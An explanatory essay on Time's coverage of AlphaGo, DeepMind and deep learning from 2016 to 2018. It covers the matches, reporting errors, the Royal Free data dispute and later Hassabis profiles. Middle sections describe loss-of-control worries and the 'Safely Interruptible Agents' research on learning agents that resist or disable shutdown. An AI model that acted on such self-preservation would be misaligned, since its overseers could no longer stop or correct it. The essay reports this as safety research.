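# Time magazine's coverage of AlphaGo, DeepMind and the deep learning boom, 2016 to 2018

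## What had AlphaGo done, and what were people worried about?

AlphaGo is a program that plays Go, a board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company owned by Google, built it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The American weekly Time covered the match, and in 2017 it put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on the Time 100, its annual list of the people it considers most influential. During these years it also ran articles on the fast-growing business of deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. Meanwhile, researchers and public figures, including some of DeepMind's own staff, were arguing about whether AI was dangerous.

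### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Each player tries to enclose more of the board than the opponent.

Chess programs search by trying a move, the possible replies, and the replies to those, then scoring the resulting positions. *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, a 2016 Scientific American article, reports that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second. It puts the possibilities in a typical chess game at about 10¹²⁰ and in Go at about 10³⁶⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. No machine can search either game to the end, but a chess program can stop after a few moves and get a rough score by adding up the values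 of the pieces. This doesn't work in Go, because all stones are alike and a stone's worth depends on the pattern around it. Players talk about "light" and "heavy" shapes and *aji*, a latent possibility in a position, and programmers had found these ideas very hard to turn into rules.

The number of moves in Go is finite but far too large to search. News reports sometimes got this wrong. Hong Kong Free Press (2017), covering a later match, wrote that Go has an "incomputable" number of moves.

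### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it used two neural networks to limit how many moves it considered and how far ahead it looked. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections. Deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with many layers. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) describe a "policy network" that predicts likely good moves, so that the search can ignore the rest, and a "value network" that estimates the winner from any position, so that the search need not continue to the end of the game.

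On AlphaGo's turn, the policy network rates the possible moves. The program then simulates a promising line of play, with the policy network suggesting moves for both sides, until it reaches a position for the value network to evaluate. That estimate counts for or against the move that began the line. AlphaGo repeats this many times, simulating the more successful moves more often, and plays the move that did best in simulation. This technique is called Monte Carlo tree search, and older Go programs used it without the networks. Deep Blue had examined thousands of times more positions per move than AlphaGo did.

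DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. It reached 57 percent accuracy, up from the previous record of 44 percent. Imitation alone would not produce a program better than the people it imitated, so DeepMind then had the network play against versions of itself and strengthened whatever led to wins. This is called reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a reward. The improved policy network could beat the best existing Go programs without search. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network on another 30 million positions from self-play.

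AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin. In an example from Scientific American, it would choose a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. This made sense of some moves that had looked weak to commentators.

Silver and Hassabis thought AlphaGo was most significant for using general learning methods and no hand-written rules of good play, and they hoped the methods would carry over to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Scientific American found no genuinely novel insight in the algorithms, only known techniques and superb engineering. Both can be right, since the methods were general but old, although the program they produced could only play Go.

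### The matches

| Opponent | Dates | Place | Result for AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion | 5–9 October 2015 | London | Won 5–0 |
| Lee Sedol, top player of the previous decade | 9–15 March 2016 | Seoul | Won 4–1 |
| Ke Jie, world number one | 23–27 May 2017 | Wuzhen, China | Won 3–0 |

DeepMind played the Fan Hui match behind closed doors and announced the result on 27 January 2016, when the journal Nature published its technical paper. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on level terms on a full-sized board. The company called it the first time a program had beaten a professional, but earlier programs had beaten very strong professionals after a head start of four or five stones.

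Fan was not among the world's top 300 players, and Lee, one of the best players alive, expected to win 5–0 or at worst 4–1 after studying the games. He lost the first three games. Few professionals would have considered AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, but commentators came to admire it. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move 78, which fans named the Touch of God, and Hassabis (2016) recorded in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo then made a mistake at move 79. A DeepMind engineer later explained that the program had rated Lee's move as improbable and so had no good continuation ready. This weakness had not shown in the first three games.

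Hassabis also wrote that the victory came "a decade earlier than many predicted". Some experts had thought a program of this strength was ten years or more away, while others had said at least five. The win came sooner than either group expected, which mattered to the argument about safety because people who doubted that AI was dangerous often did so because they expected progress to be slow.

By the time of the Ke Jie match, DeepMind had a much stronger version of AlphaGo. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo was not designed to maximize its margin, so the score is a poor measure of how close Ke came to winning. Hassabis and Silver (2017) then announced the program's retirement from competition in *AlphaGo's next move*. That October, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play without any human games and beat the version that had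 played Lee by 100 games to none.

### DeepMind and the uses of deep learning

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying the company. The founders had attached ethical conditions to the sale. Google did not disclose the price, but the news agency AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. A figure of £400 million also circulated, which would have been well above that range at the exchange rate of the time.

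In the Fortune article *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, Kopytoff (2014) presented Google's purchase of DeepMind as a way to predict what people want before they ask and to fend off rivals. DeepMind was then best known for a program that had learned to play old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

Deep learning was already in wide use by 2016, and many people who read about AlphaGo had it on their phones. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor 2016), an essay by a medical researcher, describes how two students of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton built a speech recognition system in 2009 that soon outperformed rivals that had been refined for thirty years. By 2012, Android phones used their work for voice commands. Facebook used the same family of image-recognition networks as AlphaGo to label the pictures that its users posted. Neural machine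 translation was improving quickly but, according to Taylor, still trailed older methods.

### What people feared

People had two kinds of worry about AI, and some voiced both. One was about near-term harms from systems already in use or close to it. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in which more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including Hassabis, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They thought such weapons would be feasible within years.

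The other worry was loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems more capable than people could act against human interests and be impossible to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had also signed the weapons letter, had repeated the warning to much larger audiences. The argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable system has a reason to prevent that, even if it is not malicious.

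Taylor called such scenarios "dystopian fantasies" that were not worth worrying about yet. He thought the real issues were economic upheaval and the growing dominance of the few corporations with enough computing power and data. Scientific American's explanation of AlphaGo also ended with possible consequences for employment, surveillance and inequality. But Taylor gave no reason why a very capable system would accept being switched off, only a judgement that the question was premature. By contrast, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought AlphaGo showed that AI had advanced faster than people expected, so researchers needed to develop methods for keeping it under human control.

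People at DeepMind had spoken early about the danger of AI. In 2011, Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. But in the company's AlphaGo posts of January 2016 and May 2017, Silver and Hassabis looked forward to scientific and medical benefits and mentioned no risks. A reporter who worked only from those posts would have written a progress story, an article that presents a new ability as an achievement and discusses its uses but not its dangers.

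In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (June 2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute considered a machine that learns by reinforcement, as AlphaGo did, and a human operator who sometimes has to press a "big red button" to stop it from doing harm. If the machine loses reward when it is stopped, it may learn to avoid being stopped, for instance by disabling the button.

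Their example was a warehouse robot. It earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, so it should prefer to go out. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, for a reward of 0. Because the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has more incentive to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

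Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should temporarily override the agent's behaviour, and that the agent should go on learning as if no interruption would ever happen again. Some standard algorithms already manage this. Q-learning, for one, estimates the long-run reward of each action by adding the reward just received, *r*, to a discounted estimate for the best action available next:

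*r* + γ max Q(next state, any action)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula does not use the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced shutdown does not change the estimate. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken instead of the best one, so interruptions distort what it learns, though a simple modification fixes this.

These proofs concern idealised learners. They assume that the designers have specified the right reward, and the Q-learning result describes what an agent eventually learns after unlimited exploration of a finite environment. Nobody had shown that a large neural network acting in the world would not resist interruption. Still, DeepMind had put its name to a paper that treated resistance to shutdown as a problem worth solving.

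The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the paper on 1 June. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) tied it to "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that helps its operators correct or replace it without resisting. Oxford also publicised the work, and Pickles, in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, presented it as a joint effort with DeepMind. Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s June 2016 Newsletter* (2016) listed BBC News and Newsweek among the outlets that covered the paper and described the coverage as "often hyperbolic". Time's reporters could not have known of the paper during the Lee match in March, but by 2017 it was easy to find.

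### What counts as Time's coverage

Time was a weekly news magazine with a large website, and it changed owners twice in 2018. On 31 January the media company Meredith completed its purchase of Time Inc., which owned Time and also published Fortune. In September Meredith agreed to sell Time for $190 million to Marc Benioff, a founder of the software company Salesforce, and his wife Lynne, and the sale closed that autumn. Fortune went to a different buyer. In 2016 and 2017 the two magazines were still sister titles, so Time's website could republish Fortune's articles, which had a business magazine's interest in markets and competitors.

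Time's own staff wrote only part of what appeared under its name, and their articles are the best evidence of how the magazine understood a subject. Wire stories are weaker evidence because agencies such as the Associated Press and AFP sell the same text to many outlets. A wire story on Time's site shows that an editor thought it worth running, but the agency chose most of the facts in it. For the Time 100 tributes, Time usually invites a guest to write each one, often someone who knows or admires the subject, and the guest is expected to praise them. Time also sold special editions, single-topic magazines that stayed on newsstands for months and could mix new writing with older material from its archive.

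## How did Time report AlphaGo's victories?

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, Time's website published a report of about 400 words, *Google's AI Just Did Something Nobody Thought Possible* (Fitzpatrick, 2016). Alex Fitzpatrick presented the result as the latest in a line of machine victories over people, beginning with Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov and the *Jeopardy!* victory of IBM's Watson over the quiz champion Ken Jennings. He then explained the rules of Go, attributed the game's difficulty for computers to its huge number of possible boards, and called it "something of a holy grail for AI researchers". Turning to the Nature paper, he outlined the method and reported the program's record against other software and its 5–0 win over Fan. He ended by saying that AI experts would now have to apply the technique in fields such as medicine and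 business.

Fitzpatrick mentioned no danger, either near-term harm or loss of control. The closest he came was a joke about computers making the human mind "look quaintly antique". His article is a progress story, and much of its framing matches DeepMind's. Hassabis had also called Go a "holy grail" and compared the win with Deep Blue's, in remarks that appear in the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). DeepMind had mentioned the analysis of disease as a future use in its announcement. Fitzpatrick quoted one sentence of the Nature paper and interviewed nobody, so no outside researcher could disagree or raise a worry. He did not name AlphaGo, Fan or Hassabis.

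### How accurate the article was

The headline's claim that AI had done the impossible is wrong, and Fitzpatrick's own quotation from the Nature paper contradicts it. DeepMind's researchers called the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". People who expect something in ten years think it is possible, and some experts had expected it in five. Facebook was also working on a Go program, as Fortune (2016) reported the same day. Editors often write headlines, so the mistake may not be Fitzpatrick's. It matters for safety because someone who read only the headline would miss that the win came years early, which suggests that people may have less time than they thought to prepare for other AI abilities.

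Fitzpatrick gave the number of "possible boards" as 10⁷⁶¹. A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, and each is empty, black or white, so the number of arrangements cannot be more than

3³⁶¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷²

Only about 1.2 percent of these are legal, which leaves roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Fitzpatrick's figure is too large by nearly 600 orders of magnitude. It had circulated as an estimate of possible games, which far outnumber positions because each game is a sequence of positions. Even as an estimate of games, it is doubtful. One rough method assumes ten reasonable choices on each of 361 turns, which gives 10³⁶¹, so the 7 in Fitzpatrick's exponent may have begun as a misprint for 3.

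The correct number would have supported Fitzpatrick's point just as well. John Tromp, a computer scientist who worked on the exact count, told the American Go Association (2016) that Go has about 10^125 times as many positions as chess. But size alone does not explain why Go was so hard for computers. Fitzpatrick wrote that chess programs map out the results of every possible move and that Go has too many positions for this. Chess also has too many, and he did not explain that the hard part in Go was judging a position partway through the game.

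Fitzpatrick also described AlphaGo's opponent as "one of the world's best human players". Fan was the European champion but ranked outside the world's top 300. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, published the same day, gave Fan's actual title. Fortune quoted Fan and reported that AlphaGo would next play Lee Sedol, a far stronger player. Fitzpatrick didn't mention the coming match, so his readers could easily have thought AlphaGo had already proved that a machine could beat the best players.

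Fitzpatrick's word for the program, "unstoppable", was also too strong. Fan had beaten it in faster games outside the formal match, according to the knowledge-management magazine RealKM, and Lee would beat it once in March.

The 99.8 percent win rate against other Go programs is correct. The Nature paper reports 494 wins in 495 games. But those opponents were weak by professional standards, since the best earlier programs had played only at the level of human amateurs. The win rate shows how far AlphaGo was ahead of other software, but it is little help in predicting how it would do against someone like Lee.

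Fitzpatrick wrote that AlphaGo used two programs that together "emulate how humans play the game", one considering the board and the other picking the next move. This is a fair rough account of the value and policy networks, although they are parts of a single program. He omitted the tree search, which Scientific American included when it described a combination of deep neural networks and "a search technique". Leaving out the search makes AlphaGo sound more like a human player relying on intuition than it was. Fitzpatrick also did not use the terms "neural network" or "deep learning", so his article gave readers no way to connect AlphaGo with the speech recognition already on their phones.

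Finally, Fitzpatrick wrote that whoever has the most stones on the board wins. AlphaGo's matches used Chinese scoring, which counts a player's stones plus the empty points they surround, so a player with fewer stones can win. His rule would be nearly right if both players kept filling their own territory until they ran out of room, but players stop well before that.

AlphaGo's victories were a major achievement, but all of Time's mistakes except those about scoring and search made them look bigger than they were. The magazine described an impossible feat, vastly inflated a number, overstated the opponent's strength and presented the program as unstoppable.

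### The later matches

Searches found no Time report, by its staff or a wire agency, on the Lee Sedol match of March 2016, the Ke Jie match of May 2017 or the publication of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Time may still have published several, since the Lee match was a very large news event, watched by 60 million people in China according to RealKM, and old web pages and wire stories often disappear. The lack of results is therefore not evidence of what Time told its readers.

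Judging the magazine by Fitzpatrick's article alone would also be risky, because a publication's tone can vary widely on the same subject, as it did at Fortune, Time's sister title. After AlphaGo's first win over Lee, Darrow's (2016) headline, *Google Brain 1, Human Brain 0*, presented the match as a sporting contest. Three days later, Morris (2016), in *Google’s Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*, called the third win a "decisive step forward" for AI.

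By January 2017 an upgraded AlphaGo was beating top professionals in online games. DeepMind spoke of exploring the game's mysteries in a "spirit of mutual enlightenment". Fortune (2017) doubted that this optimism would mean much to people whose livelihoods were at stake, and linked AlphaGo's wins to Japanese insurance workers whom AI was replacing.

Fortune ran two Reuters stories on the Ke Jie match in May 2017. *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game of Go* (2017) presented the first game as a boost for Google as it tried to return to the Chinese market. *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) described the series as a test of how far computers could compete with humans at complex tasks.

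When AlphaGo retired a few days later, Morris (2017) called its rapid rise "ominous". He argued that no skill or job was truly safe from AI, because people had expected Go to be safe and it was not. That is a lot to conclude from one board game, since Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and no harm in losing practice games. A program can therefore learn it by playing itself millions of times, and few jobs are like that. Still, Morris was considering what the victory meant for people who did not play Go. In October, Meyer (2017) wrote that one reason to think AlphaGo Zero a breakthrough was that it might lead to algorithms with skills that humans lack.

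Fortune's tone ranged from cheerful in Darrow's headline to alarmed in Morris's article of May 2017, so someone who had only one of them would misjudge the magazine's coverage. Time's coverage may have varied as much.

### Safety in other outlets' reports

Other journalists did connect AlphaGo with the control of AI. The clearest example is Mariëtte Le Roux's *Rise of the Machines* (2016), which the wire agency AFP released on 12 March 2016, the day Lee lost his third game and with it the match. It opened with experts' view that the result showed a need to keep AI under human control. In an email to Le Roux, Stuart Russell warned that faster progress made human control more urgent and said that the task would take an entirely new discipline of research.

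Le Roux also reported opinions other than Russell's. Anders Sandberg of Oxford did not think Lee's defeat meant doom for humanity, provided that people chose to make AI safe and beneficial and not just highly capable. He added that most world-changing AI goes unnoticed, in jobs such as routing internet traffic and trading shares, and deserves more attention than symbolic contests. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason to speak of fears and hoped for advances in health and space exploration. Le Roux also listed everyday benefits, including robots that might care for the sick. She raised the risk of losing control of AI without predicting catastrophe, and she made clear that experts disagreed.

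The next day, *AlphaGo's victory means the world is about to change* (2016), on the technology site The Next Web, carried the same warning from Russell. It shortened the words Russell had sent AFP, included another sentence very close to one of Le Roux's, and did not mention AFP. The two stories therefore amount to one piece of reporting on Russell's views.

The Next Web also went further than its evidence. Russell had said that methods were improving faster than expected, and the site concluded that general AI would arrive sooner than people had thought. That may follow, but Russell gave no date in the quotation, and a program that plays only Go is weak evidence for one. The site left out the practical part of Russell's message, his call for a new field of research. It did quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thought people should pay attention but not be scared.

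The day after the match ended, the University of Sydney's *Defenceless against artificial intelligence* (2016) publicised a warning from two of the university's machine-learning researchers that people might become defenceless against AI unless they kept it under control.

Burton-Hill (2016) profiled DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, for the British Sunday newspaper the Observer in *The superhero of artificial intelligence*. The rest of the headline was a question about whether "this genius" could keep AI in check, and the line beneath it was about what the work would mean for the future of humankind. The headline expressed both admiration and doubt, though it also made safety sound like a matter of one man's talent. Such questions fit in a long profile but not in a same-day news item.

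These pieces stand out because they raised the issue, so they are not a fair sample of the press. Fitzpatrick's tone may have been closer to the norm. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that early American coverage often celebrated AI's potential and that attention to bias, jobs and surveillance grew later.

Fitzpatrick also wrote six weeks before Le Roux, when Fan was the only professional AlphaGo had beaten. By mid-March it had beaten one of the best players alive, and Russell was responding to that.

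### Did a short news item need to discuss risk?

Fitzpatrick's silence about the dangers of AI can reasonably be defended. He had about 400 words, most of his readers had never played Go, and the news was that a program had won a board game. AlphaGo was no danger to anyone, and reporters do not discuss a field's dangers in every story about it. Google wrote after the Lee match that it was still a long way from a machine that could learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. Fitzpatrick could not have cited DeepMind's paper on interruptible agents, which did not appear until June. A hurried line about machines taking over might also have misled readers more than silence did, as The Next Web's leap to general AI suggests.

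Fitzpatrick went beyond the board game, writing that such challenges had pushed the boundaries of AI before and ending with medicine and business. AlphaGo could do nothing in either field, so he was speculating about where its methods might lead. Speculating about benefits made possible harms relevant too, and material on them was easy to find. Hawking and Musk had already issued their warnings, and the open letter on autonomous weapons, which Hassabis signed, was six months old. Fitzpatrick also reported that the win had come about a decade early, the fact on which Russell would base his argument, but he used it only to show how impressive the win was.

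The defence therefore answers the charge that he neglected a duty. A short report that covered only the match could have left out risk without misleading anyone. The defence is weaker for an article that predicted only benefits, although one sentence on jobs or weapons would have been enough to balance a one-sentence forecast. Lack of space does not excuse the factual errors either, because correcting them would not have taken more words. "The European champion", for example, is shorter than "one of the world's best human players".

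## What did Time's 2017 tribute to Demis Hassabis say about safety?

Hassabis appeared on the Time 100 list on 20 April 2017, about fifteen months after Fitzpatrick's article. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who worked for Google, wrote the tribute and devoted about a quarter of it to safety.

Time's editors choose the names, with advice from people on earlier lists, and ask guests to write most of the tributes. Time's editor, Nancy Gibbs (2017), wrote in her letter introducing *The 100 Most Influential People in the World 2017* that some challenges are best explained by people who have shared them, so she had asked a former White House chief of staff to write about the current one. Some guests also had business ties to their subjects. Tim Cook of Apple wrote about the president of Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company in which Apple had invested. Guests did not have to be admirers.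 Can Dündar, a Turkish journalist living in exile, wrote about President Erdoğan, so Time could have chosen a sceptic to write about Hassabis.

The list put Hassabis among the "Pioneers", one of five groups, with Chance the Rapper and the fighter Conor McGregor. Hassabis was the only AI researcher on the list. In her letter, Gibbs was struck by two themes that year, mental health and the refugee crisis, and she also wrote about political division. She did not mention AI, so her letter does not show what Time's editors thought about its dangers.

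### Kurzweil's eight sentences

Kurzweil begins *Demis Hassabis* with AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol "at least a decade ahead of expectations", which he calls a historic milestone. This slightly overstates the surprise, as some forecasts had been shorter. He then credits Hassabis with three papers in Nature in two years and says they both believe AI will help to relieve poverty, cure disease and improve the environment. Up to this point the tribute is about progress, and its forecast is grander than Fitzpatrick's line about medicine and business.

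Kurzweil turns to safety in the fifth sentence, where he writes that Hassabis is "deeply committed to keeping AI safe" and calls this "of equal importance". He adds that every technology since fire has combined promise and peril, and that Hassabis has been a leader in establishing ethical guidelines "to keep AI accountable". Kurzweil ends by predicting that if "we achieve this vision", Hassabis will probably have played a large part.

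The three sentences on safety take up 34 of the tribute's 131 words. Kurzweil connects new abilities with safety and ranks safety as highly as the benefits. Neither Fitzpatrick nor DeepMind, in its AlphaGo posts, had done that.

But Kurzweil is specific only about the benefits. He says that AI might cure disease, but not whether the peril is unemployment, autonomous weapons, misuse of personal data or loss of control. He also presents safety as one of Hassabis's virtues. A reader new to the subject would finish the tribute admiring Hassabis and assuming that capable people were handling the problem.

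The comparison with fire doesn't help because fire, unlike the AI systems in arguments about loss of control, has no goals and so no reason to resist being put out. Readers could have learned what keeping AI safe might involve from even a clause about Orseau's work at DeepMind on interruptible agents.

Time disclosed in a note under the tribute that Kurzweil was a director of engineering at Google, "which owns DeepMind", so readers could discount his praise. Kurzweil was well placed to know what Hassabis believed, so his tribute is reasonable evidence of those beliefs. It is much weaker evidence of how DeepMind behaved, because Kurzweil's employer was responsible for DeepMind's conduct.

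### Had Hassabis led on ethical guidelines?

Kurzweil did not say which guidelines he meant. The earliest candidates are the conditions DeepMind's founders set when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis insisted on a clause prohibiting military uses of DeepMind's technology. He later told Time that he had turned down a larger offer from Facebook, partly because Google would accept DeepMind's ethical limits. If so, he gave up money partly to secure those limits, which is better evidence of commitment than signing an open letter.

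Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Three months before the tribute, Hurn (2017) reported in the Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that the public had learned of the board only through a leak. Senior people at DeepMind had since confirmed that it existed, but Hurn wrote that the company consistently refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. A secret board may still restrain a company, but it can't make the company accountable to outsiders, who can't tell what the board has decided or whether anyone obeyed.

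DeepMind was also a founding member of the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies set up in September 2016 to develop good practice. Mustafa Suleyman, not Hassabis, was one of its first two chairs. The partnership was seven months old when the tribute appeared, so it was too early to judge it fairly. That autumn, Quartz wrote in *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* that the partnership had done little since May except retweet its board members.

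The closest match to Kurzweil's words is probably the Asilomar principles, 23 short statements from a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in California in January 2017. Hassabis and Kurzweil both endorsed them. The principles cover near-term harms such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, and they also call for planning against catastrophic risks and threats to humanity's survival. They were voluntary, and nobody was responsible for enforcing them.

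This record, the 2015 weapons letter and Orseau's research support Kurzweil's claim that Hassabis was committed to safety. Calling him a "leader" is also defensible, since he had bargained for limits on his own company's technology. The claim about accountability is harder to defend, because DeepMind's most important ethics body was secret and by April 2017 the company was in a public dispute about medical records.

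### The Royal Free records

In 2015 doctors at the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, asked DeepMind to help them develop software. This became Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a condition linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. Patient records began moving to servers used by DeepMind that November. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 but did not mention that it had received identifiable records of more than a million patients. New Scientist revealed the scale in April 2016.

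*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) examined the deal in detail five weeks before Kurzweil's tribute appeared. Julia Powles was a legal scholar at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the journalist who had broken the story, so he had a stake in its importance. They found that the data covered every admission, discharge and transfer for more than five years, including those of patients who had never had the relevant blood test. The hospitals had not told patients or asked for their consent.

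Under British rules, a hospital could assume a patient's consent to share records with people directly involved in that patient's care. For other purposes, it generally needed explicit consent or official approval. DeepMind and the Royal Free argued that the app counted as direct care for everyone whose records were shared, because any patient might develop kidney injury. Powles and Hodson replied that the same reasoning would let DeepMind hold the records of every NHS patient. By the Royal Free's figures, kidney injury affected about one in six inpatients, so as many as five-sixths of the patients might never need the app.

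Kurzweil did not mention any of this. In his defence, the tribute was very short, guest writers rarely list their subject's faults, and Streams did not use AI. Suleyman, who led DeepMind's health work, was more closely involved than Hassabis. But the original agreement did not rule out using AI on the records, and Powles and Hodson quoted DeepMind as saying that it was not doing so "for the moment". The dispute over whether DeepMind answered to the people whose data it held had been public for a year. Kurzweil could have praised Hassabis's commitment to safety without claiming that he had helped to keep AI accountable.

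On 3 July 2017, after the tribute appeared, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, announced that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) states that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. The ICO asked the Royal Free to sign a commitment to change its practices and did not announce a fine.

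The ICO ruled against the Royal Free, not DeepMind. It treated DeepMind as a "processor", a company acting on the hospitals' instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind shared legal responsibility because it had considerable freedom to decide how to handle the data. A separate independent review also concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law, according to IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*. In 2023 the High Court threw out a claim against Google on behalf of the patients, as *Private by default* recounts.

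DeepMind still accepted some blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, published less than three months after Kurzweil's tribute, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had seen Streams as a tool for clinicians and not as something that "needed to be accountable to and shaped by patients". They added, "We got that wrong". Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, was conceding a failure of accountability that began in 2015.

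When DeepMind's health division launched in February 2016, it invited nine independent reviewers to examine its work. DeepMind paid the panel £50,000 a year, but the members signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). This was a serious commitment, and far more open than the secret ethics board. But the panel published its first report in July 2017, too late to reassure anyone in April. Google was disbanding the panel by 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

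### Time's later articles on Hassabis

Time later examined the kind of claim that Kurzweil had made. In January 2023 it published a long profile of Hassabis by Billy Perrigo, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). Hassabis told Perrigo that AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage civilization, and urged competitors to be more careful. Perrigo's examples included a drug-design system that researchers found they could easily repurpose to invent deadly chemicals.

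TIME presented Hassabis's caution as genuine, but Perrigo questioned whether it could bind his employer. He asked whether the ethics board from the Google sale existed, and Hassabis said he could not confirm or deny it because it was "all confidential", although his colleagues had confirmed it years before. Perrigo added that neither DeepMind nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to stop Alphabet from using its AI for surveillance or weapons.

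Time included Hassabis in its lists of influential people in AI in 2023 and 2024. A member of Time's staff wrote the 2024 entry, *Demis Hassabis* (Pillay, 2024), but it is closer to Kurzweil's tribute than to the profile. It mostly describes DeepMind's achievements and coming products. Hassabis says that AI will be hugely beneficial "only if we apply it in the right way", and that society needs to keep an eye on how it changes human relationships. Pillay names no specific danger and does not question DeepMind's record.

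When Hassabis returned to the Time 100 in 2025, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna wrote the tribute. In *Demis Hassabis*, Doudna (2025) praised his "sense of responsibility" and said his tools help people shape life "wisely". She mentioned no danger, even in general terms, so she said less about risk than Kurzweil did. Doudna did not work for Google, but she wrote that her laboratory used Hassabis's tools.

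Time also published a staff profile this time, linked to the tribute. In it, Perrigo described two kinds of risk: people using AI to do harm, for example by making a deadly virus, and AI systems acting against human wishes. He also discussed mass unemployment. He reported that the ban on military use had disappeared and that Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including Israel's. In 2017 that ban had been some of the best evidence for Kurzweil's praise. Hassabis denied that he had compromised to keep access to Google's computing power and said the world had become more dangerous. Perrigo asked what other compromises Hassabis might make as more powerful AI came closer.

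Time published this more critical work after AI had changed a great deal. Perrigo's first profile appeared weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when the dangers were much bigger news than in 2017, so the contrast doesn't prove that the magazine neglected its duty earlier. But it does show how much more Time could tell readers when it gave a reporter space and access. In an accompanying interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Perrigo asked Hassabis to describe the worst case. Hassabis listed the challenges of preventing misuse and keeping control, and said that solving them would lead to an "amazing future". Perrigo objected that this was not a worst case and asked again.

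## How did Time cover deep learning as a business?

On 29 September 2017, five months after Kurzweil's tribute, Time published a 96-page special edition called *Artificial Intelligence: The Future of Humankind* (TIME-LIFE, 2017). The following January, Time's Asian edition put Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, on its cover. The special edition and the cover story were both largely about what companies were doing with deep learning, but they also mentioned Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI, which Fitzpatrick had left out.

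### The special edition

TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) combines new writing with articles reprinted from Time and Fortune. The first part covers the history of the field and its uses in war, astronomy, medicine and work. The second is about consumer products such as toys, voice-controlled home devices and self-driving cars. The last part, "Smarter Than Us?", covers popular culture and includes a piece from the archives called "Will the Computer Outwit Man?"

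The editors included at least two chapters on near-term harms, "Machines in the Military" and "Caution: Robots Working", though the titles alone don't show how critical those chapters were. The title "Self-Driving Cars Are Safer Than You" made a bold claim about a technology that companies were still testing.

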